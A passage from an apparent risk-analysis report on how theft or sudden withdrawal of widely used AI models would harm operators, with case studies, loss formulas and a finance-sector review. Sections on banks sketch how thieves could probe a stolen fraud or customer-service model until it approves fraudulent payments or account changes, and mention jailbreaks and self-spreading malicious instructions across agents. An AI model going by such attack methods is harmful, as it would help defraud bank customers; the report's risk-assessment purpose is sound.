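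By then Glasswing covered roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure, so even defenders with no part in the dispute lost the model. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about 100 security leaders called on the government to reverse the order, arguing that it disarmed defenders.

Foreign governments had even less influence over the outcome. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it within days. TechSpot reports that the order also shut the UK's AI Security Institute out of systems it was testing, and cut off Australia, Canada and New Zealand. No stronger source has confirmed this, but it would fit a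 shutdown that covered every customer. Britain asked for an exemption, and a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web.

For some of these bodies the delay lasted long after June. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to ENISA. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the UK institute didn't get it before release either. The June order had ended by July, so it can't explain all of this. Still, a foreign body that loses a model may not get it back on the same day as American customers.

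Detailed accounts of harm to ordinary customers are scarce. The fullest comes from Legion, a US company that makes AI tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the US government less than two weeks after the shutdown. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously". Legion called the harm irreparable, arguing that a company can't regain lost ground in such a fast-moving industry. However, the lawsuit gave Legion a reason to describe the damage as severe, and it had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days.

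Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether dependence on US companies in health, education and security had become a critical weakness. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* notes that the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, had warned before the suspension that a US order could shut down services in the UK. The June order showed that an American agency could do this on a Friday evening, but no hospital, bank or utility appears to have publicly reported losing a service because of it.

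### Why this was a mild test

Fable 5 was only three days old. A careful hospital or bank takes much longer than that to test a model, so few could have depended on it for anything important. A model that operators had used for two years would be built into far more software, and staff might be out of practice at doing the work without it.

Customers also had a substitute, Opus 4.8, which they could use without a new contract or security review because it came from the same company. Many had probably been using it, or another Claude model, until the previous Tuesday. After a theft, the provider might have to distrust several of its models at once because the thief could have copied more than one. Customers would then all have to turn to other companies in the same week, and those companies might not have enough computing capacity for them.

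Finally, nobody had stolen the model, so Anthropic could satisfy the government by adding a classifier and then bring the same model back. No classifier on Anthropic's servers would affect a stolen copy, so a model withdrawn after a theft might never return.

A theft, however, would probably not require such short notice. A provider that discovered one could announce a withdrawal weeks ahead, giving operators time to prepare. It is less certain that the government would allow the delay. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). In export control, diversion means that goods reach people who are not allowed to have them, and a theft of weights is an extreme case. Restricting lawful customers would not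 recover the thief's copy, but officials who suspended a model over a narrow jailbreak might act just as quickly after a theft.

### The US government's order to stop using Anthropic

President Trump had already ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the order on 27 February 2026 in response to the company's refusal that month to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply chain risk. News Anyway notes that the government generally keeps this label for firms affiliated with foreign adversaries.

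Some of the replacement work went quickly. Reuters reported at the start of March that the State Department was moving its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Staff kept a working chatbot, but on an older model, released almost a year earlier. More specialised software was harder to change. According to Reuters, the software company Palantir had built prompts and workflows around Claude for the military's Maven system, which analyses intelligence and helps to choose targets. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the system.

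The Defense Department also allowed for exemptions. According to a 6 March memo obtained by CBS News, officials would consider them for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, if the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risk. The number granted is not public. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries despite the dispute. If those reports are correct, the government was still relying on a supplier it had officially called a danger.

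Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that paused both the president's instruction to agencies and Hegseth's label. On 8 April three appeals court judges in Washington, hearing a narrower case about the label under a different law, refused to suspend it, saying Anthropic had "not satisfied the stringent requirements" for a suspension. Both disputes were still unresolved in early July, so agency managers had to decide whether to keep replacing Claude when a court might still make the work unnecessary.

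Six months is much longer than the few hours Anthropic had in June. But the phase-out covered everything the company makes, so an agency couldn't move from one Claude model to another. A hospital that keeps Opus 4.8 as its backup for Fable 5 has the same weakness. It can cope if Anthropic withdraws one model, but not if it loses access to all of Anthropic's models.

### The theft of RSA's SecurID secrets

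In 2011 hackers broke into the security company RSA and stole secrets that millions of people relied on to log in to their employers' networks. RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a number that changes every minute. About 40 million were in use. Each token calculates its numbers from a secret value called a seed, and the customer's server uses the same seed to check them.

RSA announced the intrusion on 17 March 2011 but didn't say exactly what the hackers had taken, partly to avoid helping them. Customers had to guess how far they could still trust their tokens. On 21 May the US defence company Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its network, and said it had stopped the attackers before they took any customer, programme or employee data. RSA confirmed on 6 June that Lockheed's attackers had used information stolen from it. RSA then offered to replace the tokens of customers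 that used them mainly to protect intellectual property and company networks.

RSA's offer to replace tokens came 81 days after its announcement and 16 days after Lockheed detected the attack. Lockheed alone was replacing 45,000 tokens. EMC put the cost of dealing with the breach at $66 million in one quarter. RSA offered to help banks with many private customers watch for suspicious transactions instead of replacing every token.

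A provider whose weights were stolen could sort its customers in a similar way. It could move a bank's payment checks to another model immediately and leave a hospital's letter-drafting on the existing one for a month. The provider would need to know what each customer uses the model for, and it may not know about customers that buy the model inside another company's product.

RSA had to manufacture and ship new tokens, but their new seeds made the stolen seeds worthless, and the tokens otherwise worked exactly like the old ones. A provider can make a replacement model available over the internet in minutes, but it doesn't work exactly like the old one, so operators have to find out how it behaves. The thief can also still use the old model to attack them.

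### The CrowdStrike failure of 2024

RSA's customers had weeks to react, but a shared component can also fail in many places within about an hour. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows to watch for intruders. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that made computers crash and then crash again when they restarted. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had by then disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

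Large organisations owned a disproportionate share of the affected computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million. A later study of 2,232 US hospitals found signs of disruption at 759. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

CrowdStrike withdrew the bad update after little more than an hour, but this did not repair the machines that already had it. Technicians often had to go to each computer, start it in a special mode and delete a file. CrowdStrike said that about 97% of its Windows software was running again by 25 July, six days after the update.

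A provider could switch off a hosted model even faster, because every request goes through its servers. Restoring it would also be faster, since nobody would have to visit each customer's computers. In most cases the damage would be narrower too, because losing a model disables only the functions that use it, while CrowdStrike's error disabled the whole computer. But the CrowdStrike outage is a poor guide to how long a withdrawal after theft would last, because CrowdStrike's customers were waiting for software they already knew, while a hospital whose model is gone for good would have to find and test another.

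### The parts of replacement time

How long that takes is the hospital's replacement time, which is roughly the sum of five parts:

replacement time = detection + decision + switching + testing + approval

Detection is the time the operator takes to learn that it has a problem. A withdrawal is obvious within minutes if the operator's own software sends requests to the model, because the requests fail. It may take longer to trace if the model is inside a supplier's product. Learning of a theft can take far longer still; F5, for example, waited 67 days to announce the intrusion into its systems. Until the operator learns of the theft, its service continues, but on a model that an attacker may be studying.

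When a model is withdrawn, its customers have to decide whether to wait, go back to manual work or change models. On 12 June Anthropic said it believed the order was a misunderstanding and that it was trying to restore access as soon as possible, so waiting looked reasonable. But customers didn't know whether the outage would last days or months.

To switch models, an operator has to sign any new contract, connect the software and rewrite the prompts. It then has to test the new model on cases from its own work, including rare ones where a mistake would be serious. A regulator or an internal safety board may also have to approve the change. A company that sells diagnostic software may need a regulator's permission before it changes the model in its product, while a hospital may need no outside approval to change a model that drafts letters.

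In this hypothetical example, a hospital group uses a model to sort referrals from family doctors by urgency, and the provider withdraws the model without notice. All the figures below are assumptions, chosen only to show how the parts add up.

| Part | With a tested second model | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Decision | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Switching | 6 hours | 15 days |
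| Testing | 12 hours | 30 days |
| Approval | none, because the board approved it in advance | 20 days |
| **Total** | **1 day** | **about 70 days** |

If 400 referrals arrive each day and staff can sort 250 a day by hand, the backlog grows by 150 a day. The prepared hospital group has 150 unsorted referrals when its second model takes over, and the unprepared one has about 10,500.

The unprepared group still has a backlog when the new model starts. If the model and staff together can sort 600 referrals a day, the backlog shrinks by 200 a day and takes another 52 or 53 days to clear, so the disruption lasts about four months in total. If staff are out of practice and can sort only 200 a day by hand, the backlog reaches 14,000.

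The group could save some time by overlapping steps, such as testing a new model while the group's lawyers negotiate the contract. It could also use the new model before testing is complete and have staff check every answer, but the staff are already behind. Adding staff would help from the first day, if the group can find people who know how to judge a referral.

In June 2026, this unprepared group would have done better to wait than to switch models. Its model would have returned after about 19 days, long before the group could have finished switching, with a backlog of 2,850 referrals. After a theft, the model might never return, and each day of waiting would add another 150 referrals to the backlog.

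## How dependence multiplies the loss

The hospital group with no tested second model ended its 70 days with about 10,500 unsorted referrals. If the provider withdrew the group's main model after a theft, every other hospital, bank and utility using it would start its own backlog on the same day. The total expected loss depends on how many organizations use the model, how long each takes to recover and how likely a theft is.

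### A simple loss model

For attacks on deployments, meaning single installations or uses of the stolen model, a rough estimate is:

expected yearly loss = p × Σ (r × w × d × T)

Here p is the chance that someone steals the model in a given year, and Σ adds up the bracket over every deployment. Inside the bracket, r is the chance that an attacker can get something into the deployment's input, and w is the chance that the attack then works. The loss per day is d, and the replacement time in days is T. In the earlier example of the forged invoice, r was 0.9 and w was 0.125, the combined chance of misleading the model, passing the bank's other filters and getting paid.

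Suppose that r is 0.5, w is 0.2, d is $100,000 and p is 2%, and, for simplicity, that every deployment is the same.

| Deployments | Replacement time | Expected loss if a theft happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 days | $20 million | $0.4 million |
| 200 | 20 days | $40 million | $0.8 million |
| 100 | 40 days | $40 million | $0.8 million |
| 200 | 40 days | $80 million | $1.6 million |

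Doubling either the number of deployments or the replacement time doubles the loss, and doubling both quadruples it. The two often grow together, because staff who use a model for more of their work get less practice working without it.

The formula assumes that every day of disruption causes the same loss, which understates the loss for some operators. In the hospital example, a longer outage creates more unsorted referrals and also makes each one wait longer, so the total waiting time grows with the square of the replacement time. If both the number of such hospitals and their replacement time doubled, the total waiting time would be eight times as long. Other losses, such as a fraudulent payment, don't depend on replacement time, so a single sum would replace d × T in the formula.

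The chance of theft may also change as a model spreads. A model that runs in thousands of banks and utilities is more valuable to a thief, but it also earns its provider more money to spend on security. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, so the examples below keep the chance at 2%.

### One provider or four

Suppose 100 operators all use one provider, and a theft affects every operator using the stolen model. With a 2% yearly chance of theft, the expected number of affected operators is 0.02 × 100, or 2 a year. If the operators are split evenly among four providers, each with an independent 2% chance, the expected number is 4 × 0.02 × 25, which is also 2.

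The averages are equal, but incidents are more frequent and smaller with four providers than with one. The chance of at least one theft in a year rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. The chance that thefts affect all 100 operators in the same year falls from 2% to 0.02⁴, or 0.000016%, which is about one year in six million.

This exchange lowers the expected loss only if large incidents cause a greater loss per operator than small ones. They probably do, because affected operators need the same contractors, temporary staff and spare capacity from rival providers, which run short when everyone wants them at once. One way to model this is to set the total loss equal to the number of affected operators raised to the power of 1.5. An incident affecting 25 operators then causes a loss of 125 units, or 5 per operator, and one affecting all 100 causes a loss of 1,000 units, or 10 per operator.

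| Operators affected in a year | Total loss (units) | Chance with one provider | Chance with four providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98% | 92.2% |
| 25 | 125 | none | 7.5% |
| 50 | 354 | none | 0.23% |
| 75 | 650 | none | 0.003% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2% | 0.000016% |
| **Expected loss per year** | | **20 units** | **about 10.2 units** |

This result depends on the assumed power of 1.5, which nobody has measured for AI models. The two arrangements tie at a power of 1, and four providers do worse at any power below that. At 0.8, the expected loss is about 0.8 units with one provider and 1.04 with four. The power could be below 1 if a single replacement, developed and tested once, worked for every customer. Scarcity probably matters more when recovery needs people at each site, as it did after CrowdStrike's faulty update.

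The example also assumes that all four providers guard their weights as well as the single one would, which smaller companies may not manage. If each of the four had a 4% yearly chance of theft, the expected loss would be about 21 units, slightly more than with one provider at 2%.

### Thefts and weaknesses in common

The assumption most likely to fail is that thefts from different developers are independent. A thief who finds a flaw in one cloud company's systems might be able to copy the weights of every developer that stores them there. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), states that three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking on which AI agents run.

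Suppose half of each provider's 2% risk comes from an event that exposes all four at once. The chance that all 100 operators are affected in the same year rises from one in six million to about one in a hundred, and the expected loss rises from 10.2 units to about 15. If the whole risk were shared, the expected loss would be 20 units, the same as with one provider.

Even when only one provider's weights are stolen, other providers' customers may be at risk, because attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another. If a fifth of those customers are vulnerable, a single theft affects 40 operators instead of 25. The expected number affected rises from 2 to about 3.2 a year and the expected loss to just over 20 units, so the advantage of having four providers disappears. The share of attacks that transfer therefore matters about as much as the number of providers.

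Trout and colleagues describe several weaknesses that could affect every provider's models within a short time. They include jailbreaks that work on all of them, malicious instructions that copy themselves from one AI agent to the next, and flaws in the common software that connects models to other tools. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss.

The same report gives two reasons why one provider's failure might do less damage than the example assumes. A provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup with another provider. These backups help most in a short outage, since the other provider may not have the capacity to serve everyone after a permanent withdrawal.

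### How failures spread between sectors

The theft of a model can harm an operator that doesn't use the model but depends on another operator that does. *A linear input dependence model for interdependent networks* (2021) gives the example of a subway that stops when the power company supplying it fails. Engineers call this a cascading failure.

The input-output inoperability model is a common way to estimate how far such failures spread. Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang developed it in 2001 from the tables that economists use to record what each industry buys from the others. Inoperability is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 a sector works normally, at 1 it has stopped, and at 0.1 it has lost a tenth of its function. A slightly simplified version of the equation in *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) is:

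q = Aq + c

The list q gives each sector's final inoperability, and c gives the damage it suffers directly. Each entry in the dependency table A is the share of one sector's inoperability that passes to another. Solving for q gives q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

Take telecommunications and electricity. Suppose that every 1% of telecom service lost costs the power sector 0.2%, because grid operators control distant equipment over telecom networks. Every 1% of power lost costs telecoms 0.5%. An attack using a stolen model then disables 10% of telecom service directly and does nothing to the power companies, which don't use the model:

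telecom = 0.10 + 0.5 × power

power = 0.2 × telecom

In the first round, telecoms lose 10%. As a result, the power sector loses 2%, which makes telecoms lose another 1%, which makes the power sector lose another 0.2%. The added losses shrink quickly, and the total losses settle at 11.1% for telecoms and 2.2% for power.

*An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) converts inoperability into money by multiplying each sector's inoperability by its planned output and adding up the results. If telecoms normally produce $50 million a day and the power sector $80 million, the direct loss is $5 million a day. The cascade raises the total to about $7.3 million a day, or 47% more.

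If the power companies use the same model and the attack also directly disables 10% of their service, telecoms lose 16.7% of their service and power companies lose 13.3%, for a total loss of $19 million a day. An attack on a shared model therefore does harm mainly by disrupting several sectors at once, and the ordinary dependencies between them then make the damage worse.

This model is linear, so two simultaneous shocks do exactly as much harm as the same two shocks in different years. It therefore leaves out the shortage of contractors and substitutes that favoured four providers in the earlier example. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes computable general equilibrium models, which can represent both non-linear effects and the substitutes that people find when a service fails. The linear model can understate the loss because it omits shortages,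 or overstate it because it omits substitution.

The dependency table may also be out of date. Tables built from purchases between industries show what a utility pays its telecom company, but not whether two utilities' software suppliers rely on the same AI model. Thapa and colleagues point out that a failure may take hours to pass through physical links, giving operators time to respond, while one passing through linked software could spread before anyone intervenes. The dependency model calculates the final level of damage, but not how long people would have to prevent it.

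### Losses that grow with use of the stolen model

The first formula covers attacks on deployments. Withdrawal needs a different one, because the provider's decision reaches every deployment whether or not an attacker could:

expected yearly loss from withdrawal = p × v × Σ (d × T)

Here v is the chance that a theft leads to a withdrawal. Misuse against infrastructure needs a formula with no deployments in it:

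expected yearly loss from misuse = p × n × u × D

Suppose the thief attacks 500 organisations (n), the stolen model raises the chance of breaking into each by 1% (u), and each extra break-in costs $10 million (D). Suppose also that v is 25% and the other figures are the same as in the first example.

| Route | 100 deployments, 20 days to replace | 200 deployments, 40 days to replace |
|---|---|---|
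| Attacks on deployments | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Withdrawal | $1 million | $4 million |
| Misuse against infrastructure | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Total per year** | **$2.4 million** | **$6.6 million** |

The first two losses quadruple, but the total rises only 2.75 times because the loss from misuse stays the same. The total is slightly too high, since withdrawing a model ends the attacks on it.

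An organisation can be a victim of AI misuse even if it doesn't use AI itself. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum's *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the insurance modelling company CyberCube, describes an attacker who used AI in early 2026 to get into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries. The attacker was not very skilled and exploited no flaw in the devices. AI helped the attacker find devices with exposed management ports and weak passwords, so a water company that used no AI could have been among the victims.

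More providers can make misuse more likely. A thief who wants a model for breaking into networks needs to steal only one good model. If each provider's model has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one of four leaks is 7.8%. So a bank worried about losing its fraud checks and a water company worried about intruders could reasonably want different numbers of providers in the market.

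### What insurers have estimated

Insurers have a strong interest in these sums because one theft could lead to simultaneous claims from thousands of customers, which they call accumulation risk. Even so, no regulator or insurer appears to have published a detailed estimate for the theft or permanent loss of a leading AI model. Trout and colleagues urge bodies such as the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority to commission such scenarios, repeating a call from a House of Commons committee. According to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker has warned that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across many industries and countries at once, and that existing methods are poor at modelling such losses.

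The nearest real events are short outages of other technology. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports industry estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion for an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025. Parametrix's estimate for large US companies after the CrowdStrike failure was of the same order, at $5.4 billion. PropertyCasualty360 (2018) reported that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had studied the hypothetical failure of a leading cloud provider, with possible causes including terrorism, flooding and an employee's mistake. A cloud company can restore the same service after any of these, but that may not be possible after a model theft.

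In 2023 Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge published a much larger scenario, a cyber-attack on a major payment system. They estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, a weighted average of three severities that range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Lloyd’s systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* gives the chance of each within five years, from mildest to most severe, as 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%, or 3.94% in total. Multiplying that total by $3.5 trillion gives about $140 billion, the expected loss that Lloyd's reports. The mildest case accounts for about half of it because it is much more likely than the others.

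Most of that damage would fall on businesses that were not attacked themselves. Lloyd's counts disruption to industries, supply chains and infrastructure that rely on the payment network, as well as lower productivity and consumer confidence. The $3.5 trillion figure would be a poor estimate for the loss of an AI model today, because people can still do much of a model's work by hand, which is not true of settling a country's card payments. The figure would be more relevant if banks came to depend on one model to move money.

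The best-known figure for AI itself comes from the AIUC report, where Trout and colleagues suggest that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. They assume that insurers suddenly stop covering AI, businesses stop adopting it, regulators react harshly and investors pull out. The scenario covers AI disasters in general, and weight theft is only one possible cause.

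Their main precedent supports a much smaller multiplier. They put the total cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money, 2.7 times the $56 billion direct loss of life and property. If "several trillion" means three, the total in the AI scenario is 30 times the direct loss of $100 billion. US government intervention kept the 2001 multiplier down, and the US economy now relies heavily on investment in AI, but these two factors would have to explain a more than tenfold difference. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes the $100 billion as a risk scenario rather than a forecast, and reports critics' objection that AIUC has a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance.

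Underwriters at Lloyd's seem less alarmed. When the Lloyd's Market Association asked its members about several ways AI might cause losses, they considered the cyber scenario the most viable. But its overall impact, based on the combined ratings for viability and size, was "moderate", the middle of the scale.

Better estimates would need data that insurers don't have. A scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude, but Laux and colleagues note that it can't easily show what for. An insurer using the loss model may therefore be able to count deployments but has to guess the loss per day, which could be trivial for a tool that drafts emails and enormous for one that approves payments. Questionnaires help a little, though the answers go out of date as companies change how they use AI.

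For now, insurers mostly limit their exposure. According to Trout and colleagues, they exclude large outages at AI providers and cap cover for AI at tens of millions of dollars. In the example above, an operator whose provider withdrew the model would lose $2 million over 20 days, and under such an exclusion it would bear the whole loss.

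## Exposure of finance, communications, IT and government

That example applies the same figure, $100,000 a day, to every use of AI. Comparing sectors requires knowing what their models do, who else uses those models and what happens when they fail.

### Five criteria for comparing sectors

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The model informs or drafts, and people decide | It proposes specific actions for approval, or acts within tight limits | It takes important actions on its own |
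| Sharing | Most operators run models that nobody else runs | A handful of providers split the sector | One or two providers' models do most of the sector's AI work |
| Outside input | Only staff and internal systems supply the input | Outsiders can influence the input indirectly | Outsiders supply the input directly |
| Speed of harm | Days or longer | Hours | Minutes or less |
| Replacement time | Less than a day | A day to a month | More than a month |

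Authority, outside input and speed matter most when a thief uses a stolen copy to prepare an attack on an operator's own AI system. If the provider withdraws the model instead, the most important factors are sharing and replacement time. None of these five factors measures exposure to a thief who uses the model to break into networks, because that thief can attack an operator that has no AI.

Adding the ratings into a single score would be misleading. For example, a city's public chatbot rates high on outside input, but an attacker who fools it gains nothing if it can only give opening hours.

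All the ratings below are judgements. No regulator or researcher has measured whole sectors on this scale, and someone with the same evidence could reasonably set many of the ratings one step higher or lower.

### What banks let AI do

Of these sectors, finance has the best data on AI use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022.

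Some of that rise may come from changes in the survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of firms and the questions both changed, and that the results describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector. Adoption figures depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another official survey, from early 2025, in which only 21% of finance and property firms had adopted AI.

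A smaller group of 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps. According to DIGIT, 80% used agents to support people's decisions, 46% had agents that act within fixed rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected agents to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Authority in finance is therefore medium.

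The figures for agents exclude older AI systems that already act on their own. Banks have used machine learning to detect fraud for more than a decade, according to a US Treasury report that ARI cites. These systems can decline a card payment while the customer is still at the till.

IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a supplier-sponsored study of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. In the study, 76% expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously, at scale, by 2031. That figure is a forecast, and SAS sells software for managing AI risk. The study also found that 42% of the banks had no defined way to switch off a model that exceeds its limits. If someone stole a model that one of those banks used to approve payments, the bank might keep running it longer than it should.

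### Banks' dependence on outside suppliers

Outside suppliers provide a growing share of the AI that matters most to banks. They supplied 39% of all systems in the UK survey, but 53% of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that the three largest providers of model APIs, which let software send requests to a hosted model, accounted for 54% of reported provider relationships. For cloud and computing, the top three accounted for 79%. These figures support a medium rating for sharing, although they count relationships and don't show how much work each provider does.

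Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they develop. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding to oversee AI they had developed themselves, compared with 24% for AI from suppliers. For highly material systems from suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms, according to Legal 500. A bank that relies on these would probably learn that the model it uses had been stolen only if the supplier told it.

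Many firms also described their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. Replacement time in finance is medium rather than high because banks can switch to fixed rules and human reviewers for some of the work, though this has drawbacks.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, was working on this dependence before Mythos. Its 2024 report on AI identified reliance on outside suppliers, and the concentration of those suppliers, as key vulnerabilities. The FSB (2025) then looked at how authorities could track these vulnerabilities using three properties of a supplier's service: how critical it is, how concentrated its market is and how easily a firm could replace it. A stolen model would do the most damage where a service is critical, its market is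 concentrated and it is hard to replace.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) says authorities find dependence on suppliers particularly hard to monitor because data are limited and AI systems lack transparency. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has started to fill this gap. In a letter to a member of the European Parliament, the ECB (2026) said it had collected information on banks' AI strategies and uses. If someone stole a widely used model, a supervisor with an up-to-date list of uses could call the most exposed banks first.

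### From a stolen model to a bank's losses

Suppose a bank's fraud model gives every payment a risk score from 0 to 100, and the bank holds any payment that scores above 80. Thieves who have copied the model can vary the amount, the time and the type of receiving account until the copy gives a score below 80. They still need access to customers' accounts, and other accounts to receive the money. If this limits them to 200 payments a day of £2,000 each, they steal £400,000 a day. The bank might not notice until customers complain. If that takes six days, the thieves will have stolen £2.4 million, and the bank will have to refund most of it.

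The bank then has to protect its customers without a model it can trust. It could hold every payment above £1,000 to a new recipient. If that stops 20,000 payments a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the bank needs about 480 people working seven hours each, and almost all the payments they check will be legitimate. The bank would probably hold fewer payments and accept some fraud while it retrains the model.

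National figures give a rough sense of the possible loss if many banks used the stolen model. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, says its members prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, or about £4 million a day. If a theft let half of that through for 30 days, the extra loss would be about £60 million, roughly 5% of the £1.17 billion that criminals stole that year. Criminals would surely attempt more fraud once they knew the checks were weak, but banks have other checks and can slow payments down.

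The stolen model could be a specialist one rather than a leading language model. FICO, a US company, says its Falcon fraud-detection software helps protect billions of payment cards. A thief who stole a model of that kind could use it to prepare attacks on many banks at once, and run it on ordinary computers.

A thief with a copy of a bank's customer-service model could also steal money by rehearsing a conversation until the copy approves a change to the phone number on a customer's account. If the bank's own assistant then makes the change, the bank will send that customer's security codes to the thief. A fixed rule outside the model, such as requiring confirmation from the old number, would prevent this. DIGIT reports that 16% of the firms already use agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments, though most of these agents probably can't change account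 details.

If the assistant only answers questions, stealing the model gives an attacker little, because anyone can already practise attacks on the live version. The bank is still responsible for the assistant's wrong answers. According to Legal 500, UK regulators said in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the duties of the organisation that deploys it.

Finance receives a lot of input directly from outsiders, including invoices, payments and chat messages. Harm can also happen quickly, because an instant transfer can pass through several accounts within minutes.

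### Financial regulators' response to Mythos

Discussion of Claude Mythos Preview dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in April 2026. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already met the heads of large Wall Street banks and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell to discuss the weaknesses the model had revealed. Anthropic had given about 40 companies, including JPMorgan Chase, access to the model. Some European regulators and executives complained that they could not judge the threat because most of them had not been able to test it.

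On 22 April an industry group convened by the Bank of England said the UK financial sector was prepared for the risk from Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Three weeks later the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury warned that firms that had underinvested in basic security would probably become more exposed. Their joint statement, which the FCA published, tells firms to fix flaws faster, manage risks from suppliers and be ready to recover quickly, and says it introduces no new expectations. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at the request of the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, to brief FSB members on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences.

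The European Union was stricter. On 25 June the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that the time available to respond to an attack had shrunk from days to minutes, according to Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences*. In a letter on 7 July, the ECB (2026) told banks to submit action plans by 31 October and said it would compare the plans and share its conclusions. InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) puts the number of banks at 110. It also reports that the ECB postponed its yearly IT questionnaire by five months to free up staff, and that it planned no penalties.

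The order and its deadline also apply to the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). Those banks faced less pressure in the US, where regulators had set no formal expectations by late May, Pape notes. In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, called for lighter treatment of lower-risk uses of AI, InfoCom reports.

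Most of this response concerns attackers who use a model like Mythos against banks, whether or not they stole it. Regulators have been slower to address the loss of a model that banks themselves use, but they have begun. At the end of August Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He called for strong recovery plans and resilient technology suppliers (FSB, 2026), and wanted firms to prepare for failures that affect many of them at once (The Record, *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*).

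In October the FCA told firms to keep fallback options and understand any reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A bank could follow this advice and still have no plan for what to do if someone steals a copy of its model and the original keeps working.

### Communications networks

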